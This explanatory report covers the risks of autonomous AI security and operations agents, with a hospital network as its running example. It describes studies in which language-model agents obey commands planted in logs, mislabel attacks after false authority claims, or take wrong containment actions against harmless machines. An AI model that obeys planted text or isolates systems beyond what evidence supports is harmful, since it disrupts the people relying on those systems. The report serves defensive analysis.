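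Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, studied agents that diagnose and repair IT systems. In their attack, an outsider with no privileges or inside knowledge sends requests that cause errors. The resulting logs contain a plausible but false explanation of the fault, along with a harmful repair, such as replacing a program with an older version that has a known security hole. The agent is still trying to do its job, and the repair looks sensible, so a person asked to approve it might agree.

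The attack worked on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and got past filters from Microsoft and Meta that look for planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes text supplied by outsiders from the telemetry. In their tests, it blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. A repair agent can usually work without an outsider's exact words, but a security agent may need them because the text of a malicious request is often the best evidence of what the attacker tried to do.

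*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often agents obey commands planted in cloud logs. The study gave eight models 32 logs with planted commands, five times each, and intercepted every command the agents issued before it could run. The agents also read 10 harmless logs as a baseline for their behaviour without an attacker.

| Model | Ran the planted command when allowed to make repairs (per cent) | Ran it when told only to report (per cent) | Tried a dangerous command after a harmless log, repairs allowed (per cent) |
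|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 30.0 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 0 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results depended heavily on the model and on whether it was plainly told not to repair anything. Noticing the attack did not reliably prevent dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72 per cent of trials and never ran the planted command, but in 19 per cent it tried a dangerous command of its own. Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, though both detected the same texts outside a log. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns, which is a fairly rough method, and newer models may behave differently.

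In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested a security assistant built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with artificial logs. Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions never made it label an attack harmless, but false claims of authority made it mislabel 68 per cent of malicious entries as harmless. Fake log formatting distorted 96 per cent of summaries. Across all types of attack and task, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6 per cent with no defence to 11.8 per cent with the strongest defence.

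Pandey and Bhujang planted text only in malicious entries, so their results cover attempts to hide real attacks. The opposite manipulation would make an assistant report an attack that never happened. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* warns that analysts who have found a system reliable may believe invented signs of compromise, but it gives no success rate. If an agent could also isolate machines, a fabricated report about the radiology server might be enough to take that server offline.

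### Access, defences and cases outside the laboratory

The allergy attack, the spam attack and the planted log entries all require little more than the ability to send something to the organisation. Shifting a baseline requires control of a substantial share of the data behind it. Pasquini and colleagues also describe two earlier studies on misleading reinforcement-learning defenders, by Molina-Markham and colleagues and by Burbano and colleagues. Both studies assume an attacker who already has privileged access to part of the system. That attacker can already damage the machines under their control, but a misled defender might also shut down machines the attacker cannot reach.

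Attackers can corrupt the manuals and incident histories that operations agents consult, according to a survey described in Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*. They can also flood these collections with documents that make an agent refuse to act, which stalls the response to a real incident.

No single defence covers all these routes. Robust statistics and pooled data make a baseline harder to move, but they do not protect against a false log entry that an agent accepts without checking. Cleaning the telemetry and limiting the agent's permissions help against false entries. The Wells Fargo rule of keeping flagged events out of the baseline until review does not stop gradual poisoning, which stays below the threshold for flagging. If an attack succeeds, good records help with the repair. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a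 method that divides a diagnosis into four logged stages, so that staff can find the stage that failed, correct it and rerun the work from there.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) mentions anti-virus engines and spam filters in passing as real targets, citing a 2013 industry talk for the anti-virus case. Shah cites an incident involving Amazon Q, a programming assistant, in which an attacker altered a software extension to include instructions to delete cloud resources. That attack tampered with the product itself and did not involve a baseline or a log. None of these works documents a case in which someone poisoned a baseline of normal activity to make an autonomous defence block its owner.

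Such a case might be hard to recognise, because staff who find a legitimate server isolated would probably suspect a bad threshold or a recent update before sabotage. A simpler explanation for the lack of cases is that an attacker who only wants to take a hospital offline can flood its connection with traffic, which requires no knowledge of what its detector has learned.

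## When a suspicion justifies automatic action

A high anomaly score is a reason to suspect the radiology server, whether the baseline behind it is accurate, outdated or poisoned. It justifies isolating the server only if an attack is likely enough and a mistaken isolation would do little enough harm compared with an attack.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the hospital group's machines record 10 million events a day, and 10 of them belong to attacks. The detector flags 90 per cent of the malicious events and 0.01 per cent of the legitimate ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is about 0.9 per cent. Software that isolated a machine after every alarm would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

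The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If b is the share of events that are malicious (the base rate), d is the share of malicious events that the detector catches, and f is the share of legitimate events that it flags, then

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When attacks are this rare, reducing false positives improves precision far more than catching more attacks does. Catching every malicious event would raise precision only to 1 per cent, while cutting false positives by 90 per cent would raise it to 8.3 per cent.

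People who judge such figures by intuition tend to ignore the base rate, which is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through its consequences for a small site with a few dozen workstations. Each day the site produced a million log records and suffered two intrusions, each of which left traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. The anomaly detectors in the published tests that Axelsson reviewed had rates at least ten times higher, though a few detectors of other kinds came close. Those tests are very old, but the formula applies to any detector that looks for rare events.

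Axelsson worried mainly that a security officer would soon ignore an alarm that was nearly always false. Automated software doesn't learn to ignore false alarms, but this means it isolates a machine as promptly after the hundredth as after the first. In an earlier version of the work, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson wrote that researchers in the late 1980s hoped to build detectors that could be trusted to respond unsupervised, and added in a footnote that much research was still needed.

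Figures from a working security centre are at least as lopsided. Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts collected at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022 (*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, 2024). Only 0.01 per cent were connected with successful attacks. At least 27 per cent came from failed attacks, and 49 per cent were "benign triggers", alerts that correctly described an event with a legitimate business reason. Security analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers.

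The archive transfer at the hospital was a benign trigger. It was harmless, but the detector was right that the server had contacted an unusual number of machines. An analyst can tell a benign trigger from a detection error and close the alert, but an automated defence isolates the server in either case. A failed attack, however, may still justify a block. For example, it may be sensible to block an outside address that is guessing passwords even if every guess fails. The 0.01 per cent figure therefore understates how often an automatic block would have been justified. The supercomputing centre has blocked some addresses automatically since 2020, but it runs an unusually open network, so its proportions may not apply to a hospital.

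Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms would be risky, because the alerts already miss some attacks. Yang and colleagues had detailed reports on 11 successful attacks from the same period, and the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of them.

Combining signals is more promising. In the hospital example, an alarm is 9,000 times as likely after a malicious event as after a legitimate one (90 per cent against 0.01 per cent). One alarm therefore raises the odds of an attack from 1 in a million to about 9 in 1,000. A second alarm, from an equally good detector whose errors are independent of the first's, would raise them to 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99 per cent. A product could reach the 99 per cent precision that Microsoft claims for its automatic disruption in this way, even though attacks are rare.

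However, independence is hard to achieve. If half the legitimate events that trigger the first detector also trigger the second, the precision of two alarms together is only 1.6 per cent. Two detectors are likely to make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same faulty logs or if neither has access to the technician's calendar.

### How sure the software needs to be

Let p be the probability that a particular alarm is real. F is the cost of a needless action, and M is the loss that a justified action avoids, after subtracting the disruption that the action causes. Acting gains M with probability p and loses F with probability 1 − p. On average it is better than doing nothing when

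pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose M is 20 units of harm. Isolating a laptop by mistake causes 1 unit, so the software should isolate it when the probability of an attack is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Isolating the central login server by mistake causes 200 units, because nobody can log in without it. The threshold for the server is therefore 200/220, or about 91 per cent. An alarm with an even chance of being real would justify isolating the laptop but not the login server. The hospital's single limit of six standard deviations doesn't account for this difference.

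Under this rule, weak evidence can still justify some actions. With a precision of 0.9 per cent, acting is better on average than not acting if M is more than about 111 times F. Blocking an unfamiliar foreign address for an hour might meet that condition, since the hospital would lose almost nothing if the address turned out to be harmless.

Estimating M is the hard part. An intruder who controls the login server can reach nearly everything else, so stopping an attack there may avoid a much larger loss than stopping one on a laptop. If M for the login server is 2,000 instead of 20, the threshold falls from 91 per cent to 9 per cent. Two security teams that accept the formula and agree on the cost of an outage could therefore still give the software opposite instructions because they estimate M differently.

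It is often easier to reduce F than to become more certain. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a test in which a web server had two connections to the same outside machine, one carrying monitoring data and the other an attacker's commands. A rule that blocked the whole address would have cut off the monitoring too. The language-model agent identified the program and port behind the malicious connection and blocked only that port. Blocking one port in error would also interrupt less than blocking the whole address.

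The rule also requires a probability, which an anomaly score does not provide. A product's average precision is not a safe substitute. Suppose a product makes 1,000 containments and 990 are correct, a precision of 99 per cent. If 20 of the containments are of login servers, and 8 of the 10 mistakes are among those 20, precision on login servers is only 60 per cent, far below the 91 per cent the rule requires. Mistakes could plausibly concentrate there because login servers legitimately contact many machines and handle many passwords, as an intruder would.

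The formula compares acting now with never acting, but the software can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for this purpose. It argues that acting on every signal is too costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring every signal makes the detector useless. Whether the software has time to wait depends on how fast the attack moves.

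### Independent and common-mode errors

The action rule treats each alarm separately, which is misleading if one fault can set off thousands. For example, two defence products might each protect 10,000 machines. Product A wrongly isolates 0.1 per cent of machines a day, and each error is independent of the others. Product B makes no mistakes on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day it wrongly isolates every machine. Both average ten wrong isolations a day, so comparing their average error rates would rank them equal.

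On most days, product A isolates between 4 and 16 machines, and staff can deal with them one by one. It would isolate more than 30 machines on fewer than one day in ten million. Product B has a common-mode error, which can affect every machine at once, and when that happens the whole hospital group stops.

A buyer who tested both products for 90 days would probably favour product B, the more dangerous one. In that time, product A would make about 900 mistakes, while product B would have a 91 per cent chance of making none. Over a year, however, product B would have a 31 per cent chance of shutting down the whole organisation at least once.

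Averages hide the difference because losing 10,000 machines on one day counts the same as losing 10 machines on each of 1,000 days. In a hospital, losing them all on one day is much worse, since a nurse whose workstation fails can use the next one only if it works. If harm grew with the square of the number of machines lost, product B would do about 900 times as much harm as product A on average. The square is an arbitrary choice, but product B would also be worse under any measure in which harm grows faster than the number of machines lost. This comparison leaves out the further failures that a wrong isolation can cause.

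Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If n machines each have probability p of a wrong isolation, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the daily total is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With no correlation, the standard deviation is about 3 machines. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to 32, and a correlation of 1, as in product B, raises it to 316. A shared influence too weak to notice when comparing any two machines can therefore account for most of the risk to the organisation.

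Some good security practices make errors more correlated across machines. Pooling data protects a baseline against poisoning, but an error in the pooled baseline affects every machine that uses it. Central updates likewise send a bad rule to every machine.

Common-mode errors also change how likely an alarm is to indicate an attack. Suppose a real attack sets off alarms on all 10,000 machines at once on one day in 10,000, and a software fault does so on one day in 1,000. When every alarm goes off together, the probability of an attack is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. This exceeds the 5 per cent threshold for a laptop, so software that considered each laptop separately would isolate them all. To decide correctly, the software needs values of F and M that cover all the isolations together.

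### The Swedish cyber-range experiment

These calculations use invented costs and probabilities. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off on running computers. The researchers used the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, an isolated network for security exercises. On it, they built a network of 37 virtual machines for a fictional organisation that manages maintenance, spare parts and salaries.

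The contest ran for 134 episodes. In each, an automated attacker called Lore had two hours, about as long as it needed to reach its goals when nobody resisted. It started on a machine that the defender could not monitor or control. Its "Guided" settings made it ignore machines that were not on the fastest path to the payroll server, while its "Exploratory" settings made it choose targets more randomly and gave it more techniques.

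In some episodes, simulated users exchanged emails, opened files and connected to remote desktops. A simulated administrator occasionally ran commands on other machines, as an intruder might. The software that detected signs of attack in the logs was deliberately broad. The simulated users almost doubled its false alert rate for each type of sign, from 1.7 to 3.3 per cent per time step.

The defenders received new alerts every 30 seconds and could switch off a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait. The researchers compared four automated defenders:

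- One did nothing at all.
- One followed a simple written rule and acted against every sign of attack it received.
- A reinforcement-learning agent called Vejde trained in a simulator where alerts were accurate.
- A second version of Vejde trained with errors in 1 per cent of its signals, both false alerts and missed ones.

Five people with experience of log analysis also did the task, always with simulated users present. They had a standard alert dashboard and could take the same two actions as the software.

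The cost of an episode was the sum over time of

r(t) = Σ (C + I) + Σ A

The first sum covers machines the attacker controls. C and I are ratings from 1 to 5 for how much each machine's confidentiality and integrity matter. The second sum covers machines the defender has disabled, and A is a similar rating for availability. Blocking a machine's traffic counts half as much as switching it off.

A workstation was rated 2 for confidentiality, 5 for integrity and 5 for availability. The penalty per step was therefore 7 points if the attacker controlled it, 5 if it was switched off and 2.5 if it was blocked. Under the action rule, switching it off is justified only if the probability of losing it to the attacker exceeds 5/7, or 71 per cent, and blocking it is justified only above 36 per cent. Both thresholds would be lower if they accounted for the protection that the action gives to other machines.

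The average costs with simulated users present were as follows. Lower is better, and "disruption" is the cost of the defender's own actions.

| Defender | Guided: attack | Guided: disruption | Guided: total | Exploratory: attack | Exploratory: disruption | Exploratory: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Written rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
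| Vejde | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Vejde trained with noise | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing worked better than any automated defender. All three active defenders cut the harm from the attack by more than 40 per cent, but caused disruption far greater than the harm they prevented. If penalties accrued every half minute, Vejde's disruption equalled switching off about ten workstations for the entire two hours.

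Against the Exploratory attacker, which compromised many more machines, only the agent trained with noisy alerts did better than doing nothing. Its results varied widely, and with roughly eight episodes per average, its lead was less than one and a half standard errors, so chance may explain part of it. But the same agent also led in the episodes without simulated users, so chance is less likely to explain the whole lead.

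Adding simulated users doing ordinary work raised the total cost of the three active defenders against the Guided attacker by between 80 and 109 per cent. It also helped the attacker against the written rule and the standard version of Vejde, possibly because each defender could take only one action at a time and spent some of its turns on false alerts.

The human defenders had far lower total penalties than the active automated defenders against both attackers, mainly because they caused less disruption. Against the Exploratory attacker, they limited the attack as well as Vejde did, with less than a tenth of the disruption. Against the Guided attacker, they let more of the attack through than any active automated defender did, and their average total penalty was slightly higher than the average for doing nothing. Only one of the three people who faced that attacker did better than the do-nothing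 average.

Five people are too few to show how human operators in general would perform, especially as three faced one attacker and two faced the other. The attacker was also slow enough that people had time to read logs and think during the two hours, and a faster attack might have reversed the ranking. On the other hand, every episode contained an attack, which favoured the automated defenders. A real network goes through many two-hour periods without an attack, when doing nothing is harmless and every isolation does harm with no benefit.

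The ranking also depends on how the organisation weighs availability against security. Nyberg and colleagues tried other weightings, but their text and formula are inconsistent about which end of the scale favours availability, so the figures here come from their table of average costs. Against the Guided attacker, with users present, harm from attacks would have to count 3.4 times as heavily for the noise-trained agent to match doing nothing, and 8.1 times as heavily for the standard version of Vejde. Against the Exploratory attacker, the noise-trained agent would still match doing nothing if harm from attacks counted 29 per cent less. An organisation with secrets to protect might reasonably prefer the more aggressive agents, while a hospital would probably give even more weight to availability than this experiment did.

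The false alerts in this experiment came from broad detection rules, and no baseline had drifted or been poisoned. The results therefore concern the decision to act on imperfect evidence, whatever the cause of the imperfection. Training the agent with false alerts reduced the disruption it caused by more than half, which suggests a partial remedy. The 1 per cent error rate in training was lower than the rate in the test, so training with a more realistic error rate might help further.

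The first version of the action that blocked a machine's traffic also accidentally stopped that machine from sending alerts to the monitoring system. After each block, the defender could no longer monitor the machine it had just judged suspicious, so it had no evidence that could show the judgement was wrong. The researchers corrected this by exempting the monitoring traffic from the block. The software also treated its commands as successful, though some never ran because message queues were full.

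In another set of rounds, a fault had disabled most of the attacker's abilities, but the researchers credited the defenders with stopping the attacker. They discovered the mistake only when they added the do-nothing defender, which also did very well because the attacker was doing nothing. A hospital that installed an automated defence and then suffered no attacks could wrongly credit the defence in the same way.

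### What other tests reward

The simulated CAGE challenges remain the best-known tests of learned defenders. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a winning entry that looks much better than the agents in the Swedish experiment. The penalty for a compromised operational server was 10 points per step, yet the agent lost fewer than 10 points on average over a contest of up to 100 steps. The agent lost no points when the opponent did nothing. But the simulation had flaws, and *CybORG++* (2024) reports that in the second challenge, only certain types of break-in reliably triggered the penalty for losing a machine, so agents could have learned to guard against the wrong things.

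The fourth challenge is closer to the hospital's problem. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes simulated users working on the network. The defenders lose points if those users cannot reach what they need, whether the attacker or the defence caused the interruption.

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits this challenge and its two standard defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. The defenders can restore a machine from a clean copy, which takes it out of service for a while. By a measure taken from KEEP itself, only 45.6 per cent of KEEP's restores were correct. The simulator deducts one point for each restore, a penalty missing from the challenge's scoring tables. This penalty accounts for 41.4 per cent of the points KEEP loses and about four fifths of H-MARL Expert's lead over KEEP.

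A better score in this challenge does not necessarily mean better judgement. Rice and colleagues tested a handwritten rule that was correct 65.2 per cent of the time by the same measure, yet finished 333 points behind KEEP. It often sent restore commands to busy agents, and the simulator discarded those commands but still deducted points for them. When the rule waited until the agents were free, its score in the audit was indistinguishable from KEEP's. Chance alone could also make two identical copies of KEEP differ by almost 15 points on the same set of contests, three times the gap between first and second place on the published leaderboard. As of November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no organisation whose live network used a response policy trained by reinforcement learning.

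Language-model agents have a similar problem with restraint. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four leading models of the time on 40 simulated incidents each. The models could read logs, emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains and reset users' accounts. Whenever they acted, they identified the real threat, but in many incidents they also acted against something harmless.

| Model | Incidents with any containment (per cent) | Incidents with a wrong containment (per cent) | Average step of first containment (of 15) | Score |
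|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 82.5 | 4.1 | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5 | 65 | 9.0 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 75 | 57.5 | 8.6 | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5 | 45 | 10.6 | 2.37 |

The four models checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38 to 54 per cent of their containment actions. They took about 0.43 wrong actions for every correct one, a precision of roughly 70 per cent. Under the action rule, that would be ample for laptops but far too low for the login server. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the figures may not describe current products.

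The most cautious model received the lowest score because of how points were awarded. A correct containment earned 1 point and a wrong one lost half a point. With M = 1 and F = 0.5, the action rule is to act whenever the probability of an attack exceeds one third. The penalties were also capped, so after enough mistakes, further ones did not lower the score. Barnes warns against using the total score to decide whether a model is ready for deployment.

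Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not measure how often the agents they tested would block something when there was no attack, because all 18 trials included one. The agents contained 13 of the 18 attacks, and every block hit the attacker's connection. The first block came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first instructions.

A different approach is to have the software consider the case against a suspicion before acting on it. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system called C-MADF with two learned policies, one that looks for threats and one that looks for innocent explanations. A model of cause and effect, learned from past records, limits the steps either policy can take, and the system refers the case to a person if the policies disagree too strongly.

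On a public set of traffic from internet-connected devices, C-MADF flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless cases, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three other detectors. It also caught more attacks than any of them. Removing the policy that looked for innocent explanations raised the false positive rate to 21.2 per cent, and removing the causal model raised it to 59.4 per cent. Both parts therefore seem to reduce false positives, at least on this data.

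C-MADF's reported precision of 99.7 per cent is much less impressive, because the reported figures together imply that the test data contained about six attacks for every harmless case. If the hospital used C-MADF to judge each of its 10,000 machines once a day, and one machine was under attack, a false positive rate of 1.8 per cent would produce about 180 false alarms, and precision would fall to about 0.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the system is ready for deployment, and they call for tests on records from working networks.

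## How one wrong judgment spreads through a network

If the hospital's software wrongly isolates the radiology server and nothing else happens, the hospital loses one server. The whole group fails only if the error reaches other machines. It can spread in four ways: copying, dependence, overload and reaction.

| Route | Input | Process | Output | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A wrong rule or baseline that a central server distributes | Each machine applies it to its own activity | The same fault on every machine where the rule matches something | Someone withdraws the rule, or it has no machines left to hit |
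| Dependence | The loss of a shared service, such as login or name lookup | Programs that need the service stop, then programs that need those programs | Healthy machines that nobody can use | The failure reaches programs that have a second server or a stored copy |
| Overload | Requests that go unanswered because of a block or an outage | Users and programs try again, and the repeats use up capacity | A service too slow to use, sometimes long after the block has ended | Retries fall, load falls or capacity rises |
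| Reaction | An action by one automated system that changes what another one monitors | Each system responds to the other's response | Accounts and connections that stay restricted | A limit on actions takes effect, or someone switches a system off |

Copying causes a common-mode error. The machines fail because they all received the same rule, so protecting the first one to fail would not have saved the others. The other routes are cascades in the strict sense, because the later failures happen only as a result of earlier ones and could have been prevented by protecting the first machine.

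### Copying

When a rule is copied to many machines, the damage is mostly determined when the rule is sent out. Suppose the rule that blocks the drug-label program reaches 80 per cent of the group's 10,000 machines, and 5 per cent of those run the program. The rule stops the program on 400 machines, regardless of how they are connected. A mislearned baseline shared by many machines works in much the same way, except that each machine fails only when its own legitimate activity crosses the limit. If that activity is a nightly backup, the machines may all fail when it runs at two in the morning.

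Restoring one machine by hand achieves little because the rule blocks the program again. Withdrawing the rule can release all 400 machines at once, provided they can still receive the correction.

### Dependence

Name lookup converts the name of a machine, such as "scan-archive", into its network address. If the hospital's software isolates the lookup server, the archive still works but programs can't find it. Programs that looked up the address recently keep using a stored copy until it expires, so the failure may take minutes or hours to appear in full. The failure then spreads from one system to the next. The records system can't find its database, so the label program can't read prescriptions from the records system, and the pharmacy stops.

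Some of these chains have only one link. If 9,000 machines need the login server and nothing depends on those machines, the failure spreads no further than them, but it would still be enough to close the hospital.

An autonomous defence can extend a cascading failure through its own responses. A workstation that has lost its usual server may try several others, which looks like an intruder scanning the network. If the software isolates the workstation for this, any machine that relied on it may also start searching for a replacement.

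### When spread dies out and when it grows

A branching model gives a rough idea of how far such a chain will go. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Starting from one failure, the expected numbers in successive rounds are

1, R, R², R³, ...

R is the average number of further wrong judgments that each wrong judgment causes. If R is below 1, each round of wrong judgments is smaller on average than the last, and the expected total, including the first, is 1 / (1 − R). If R is above 1, the rounds grow on average.

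Suppose each wrongly isolated machine at the hospital leaves 20 others searching for something they need, and the software isolates 2 per cent of those. Then R = 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, and one mistake leads to about 1.7 isolations on average, including the first, so staff might never notice that anything had spread.

Now a technician lowers the alarm threshold to catch quieter intruders, and the share rises to 6 per cent, which raises R to 1.2. If a round takes a minute, the expected total is 32 machines after ten minutes, 225 after twenty and about 1,400 after half an hour. The change looked modest, and for the first few minutes the two settings would be hard to tell apart.

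Those totals are averages over very different outcomes. Even with R at 1.2, the chain dies out about 67 per cent of the time, because the first few machines happen not to set off enough others. If a hospital tested the new threshold by isolating one machine on three separate occasions, there would be a 30 per cent chance that the chain died out every time.

R also depends on how long a mistake lasts. If an isolated machine triggers further isolations at a steady rate while it stays isolated, halving that time halves R. In this example, R would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and the chain would normally die out.

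A common-mode error can start a cascade with many failures at once. If a bad rule isolates 500 machines and each isolation causes an average of 0.4 more (R = 0.4), the expected total is 500 / (1 − 0.4), or about 830. The cascade dies out because R is below 1, but it still adds more than 300 machines to the original 500.

### What an average leaves out

All these figures are calculated as if machines were interchangeable, but 9,000 machines depend on the login server. At the original threshold, isolating that server would cause about 300 further isolations, about 180 of them directly, even though R for an ordinary machine is still 0.4.

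The model also treats every failure as a separate chance to bring a machine down. In practice, a machine with two lookup servers may survive the loss of either and stop when it loses both. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), which is meant to cover fads and riots as well as power failures, gives each node a threshold, the fraction of its neighbours that must fail before it does. With a threshold of 20 per cent, a node with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, while a node with ten neighbours fails only after two have failed.

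Watts calls a node vulnerable if the failure of one neighbour is enough to bring it down. A single small failure can become a very large cascade only if vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network. Rearranged, the condition is a branching threshold:

R = Σ k(k − 1) ρ(k) p(k) / z > 1

Here p(k) is the share of nodes with k neighbours, ρ(k) is the share of those nodes that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. The formula includes k because a spreading failure is more likely to reach a well-connected node, and k − 1 because that node can pass the failure to every neighbour except the one it came from. If every machine has four neighbours and half the machines are vulnerable, R is 1.5. If every machine has ten neighbours and 5 per cent are vulnerable, R is 0.45. *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (2012) proves, for a broader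 class of networks, that a single random failure reaches a negligible share of a very large network below the threshold, but has a real chance of reaching a substantial share above it.

More connections can therefore make a network safer, but only up to a point. In densely connected networks, most failures don't spread, because each node has plenty of working neighbours. But the rare cascade that does spread tends to be huge, and medium-sized cascades are uncommon, so a long record of harmless small failures is little help in predicting the next one. Watts borrows the phrase "robust yet fragile" to describe this.

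The protection also works only if a machine's neighbours can stand in for each other. Two lookup servers can do this. But a program that needs login, name lookup and a database stops if it loses any one of them, so each extra dependency gives it another way to fail.

Dependence can also run in both directions. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, give the example of power stations that need computers to control them, and computers that need power. In their model, every node in one network depends on a partner in the other, and a node also fails if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network. When nodes in network A fail, their partners in B fail too. This disconnects other nodes in B, whose partners in A then fail, and so on until no more nodes fail.

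By their formulas, a single random network with an average of four links per node falls apart only after losing 75 per cent of its nodes at random. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse after one of them loses about 39 per cent. Just before that point about 31 per cent of nodes still work, and just past it practically none do. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that interdependent networks collapse abruptly, while a single network breaks down gradually.

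Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, which make a single network more resistant to random failures, become a weakness when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected partner in the other. A hospital has a milder version of this problem if its password servers run on shared host machines and those hosts check administrators' passwords with the same servers. The model's exact percentages would not apply to a hospital, because hospital networks aren't random, most machines don't have a single partner elsewhere, and nobody in the model repairs anything.

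### Overload that outlasts its cause

When one machine stops, another can fail because it takes on the extra work, even if it doesn't depend on the first. If the hospital has ten equally busy login servers and the software isolates one, each of the others has to do 11 per cent more work. If it isolates two, each of the remaining eight has to do 25 per cent more. Servers that can handle only 20 per cent more than their usual load would cope with the first loss and fail after the second.

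Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, simulated this on networks where traffic takes the shortest path between every pair of nodes. Each node could carry

capacity = (1 + α) × normal load

and failed for good if traffic rerouted from elsewhere exceeded that. With a 20 per cent margin (α = 0.2), removing the busiest node from a network of 5,000 shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Removing a node at random usually did little. In a network where every node had exactly three links, no cascade followed either kind of removal, even with a margin of 5 per cent. Results for a map of the western American power grid were much worse: losing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even when every node could carry double its normal load.

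Motter and Lai used the removal of random nodes to represent breakdowns, and the removal of the busiest node to represent a deliberate attack. Wrongly isolating a server may be closer to the attack, because busy servers are the easiest for a detector to mistake for intruders.

People and programs that get no answer usually ask again. These retries make an overload worse and can keep it going after the original problem has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. Brooker (2021), a cloud engineer, thinks the paper is important but says it overstates its novelty, because control engineers and health care researchers already knew the problem well.

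*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a system becomes "vulnerable", meaning that it runs well at its normal load but may not recover from a temporary overload. For example, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, which stores copies of common answers and handles 90 per cent of requests, so the whole system can now serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. The cache failure is the trigger that starts the overload, and a "sustaining effect", such as clients retrying failed requests, keeps it going.

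*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the tipping point with a small model. A server handles three requests per round. Once more than four are waiting, the excess times out and the senders submit copies, at most three per round, which join the queue a round later. The table shows the queue after a single burst, with no new requests afterwards.

| Round | Burst of 8: waiting | Burst of 8: copies sent | Burst of 10: waiting | Burst of 10: copies sent |
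|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The burst of 8 clears in five rounds. The burst of 10 never clears, because the server removes three requests per round and the senders put three back. The server stays fully busy, so a technician looking only at its activity might think it was coping. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, in their model, this kind of lasting effect requires a feedback cycle. A cycle alone isn't enough, since an ordinary queue feeds its leftovers back into itself and still drains.

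Reversing an autonomous defence's mistake may therefore not undo its effects. If the hospital's software blocks a login server for ten minutes, thousands of programs may be retrying by the time someone lifts the block, and the server may fail under the backlog. The software could also mistake the surge for a flooding attack and impose another block.

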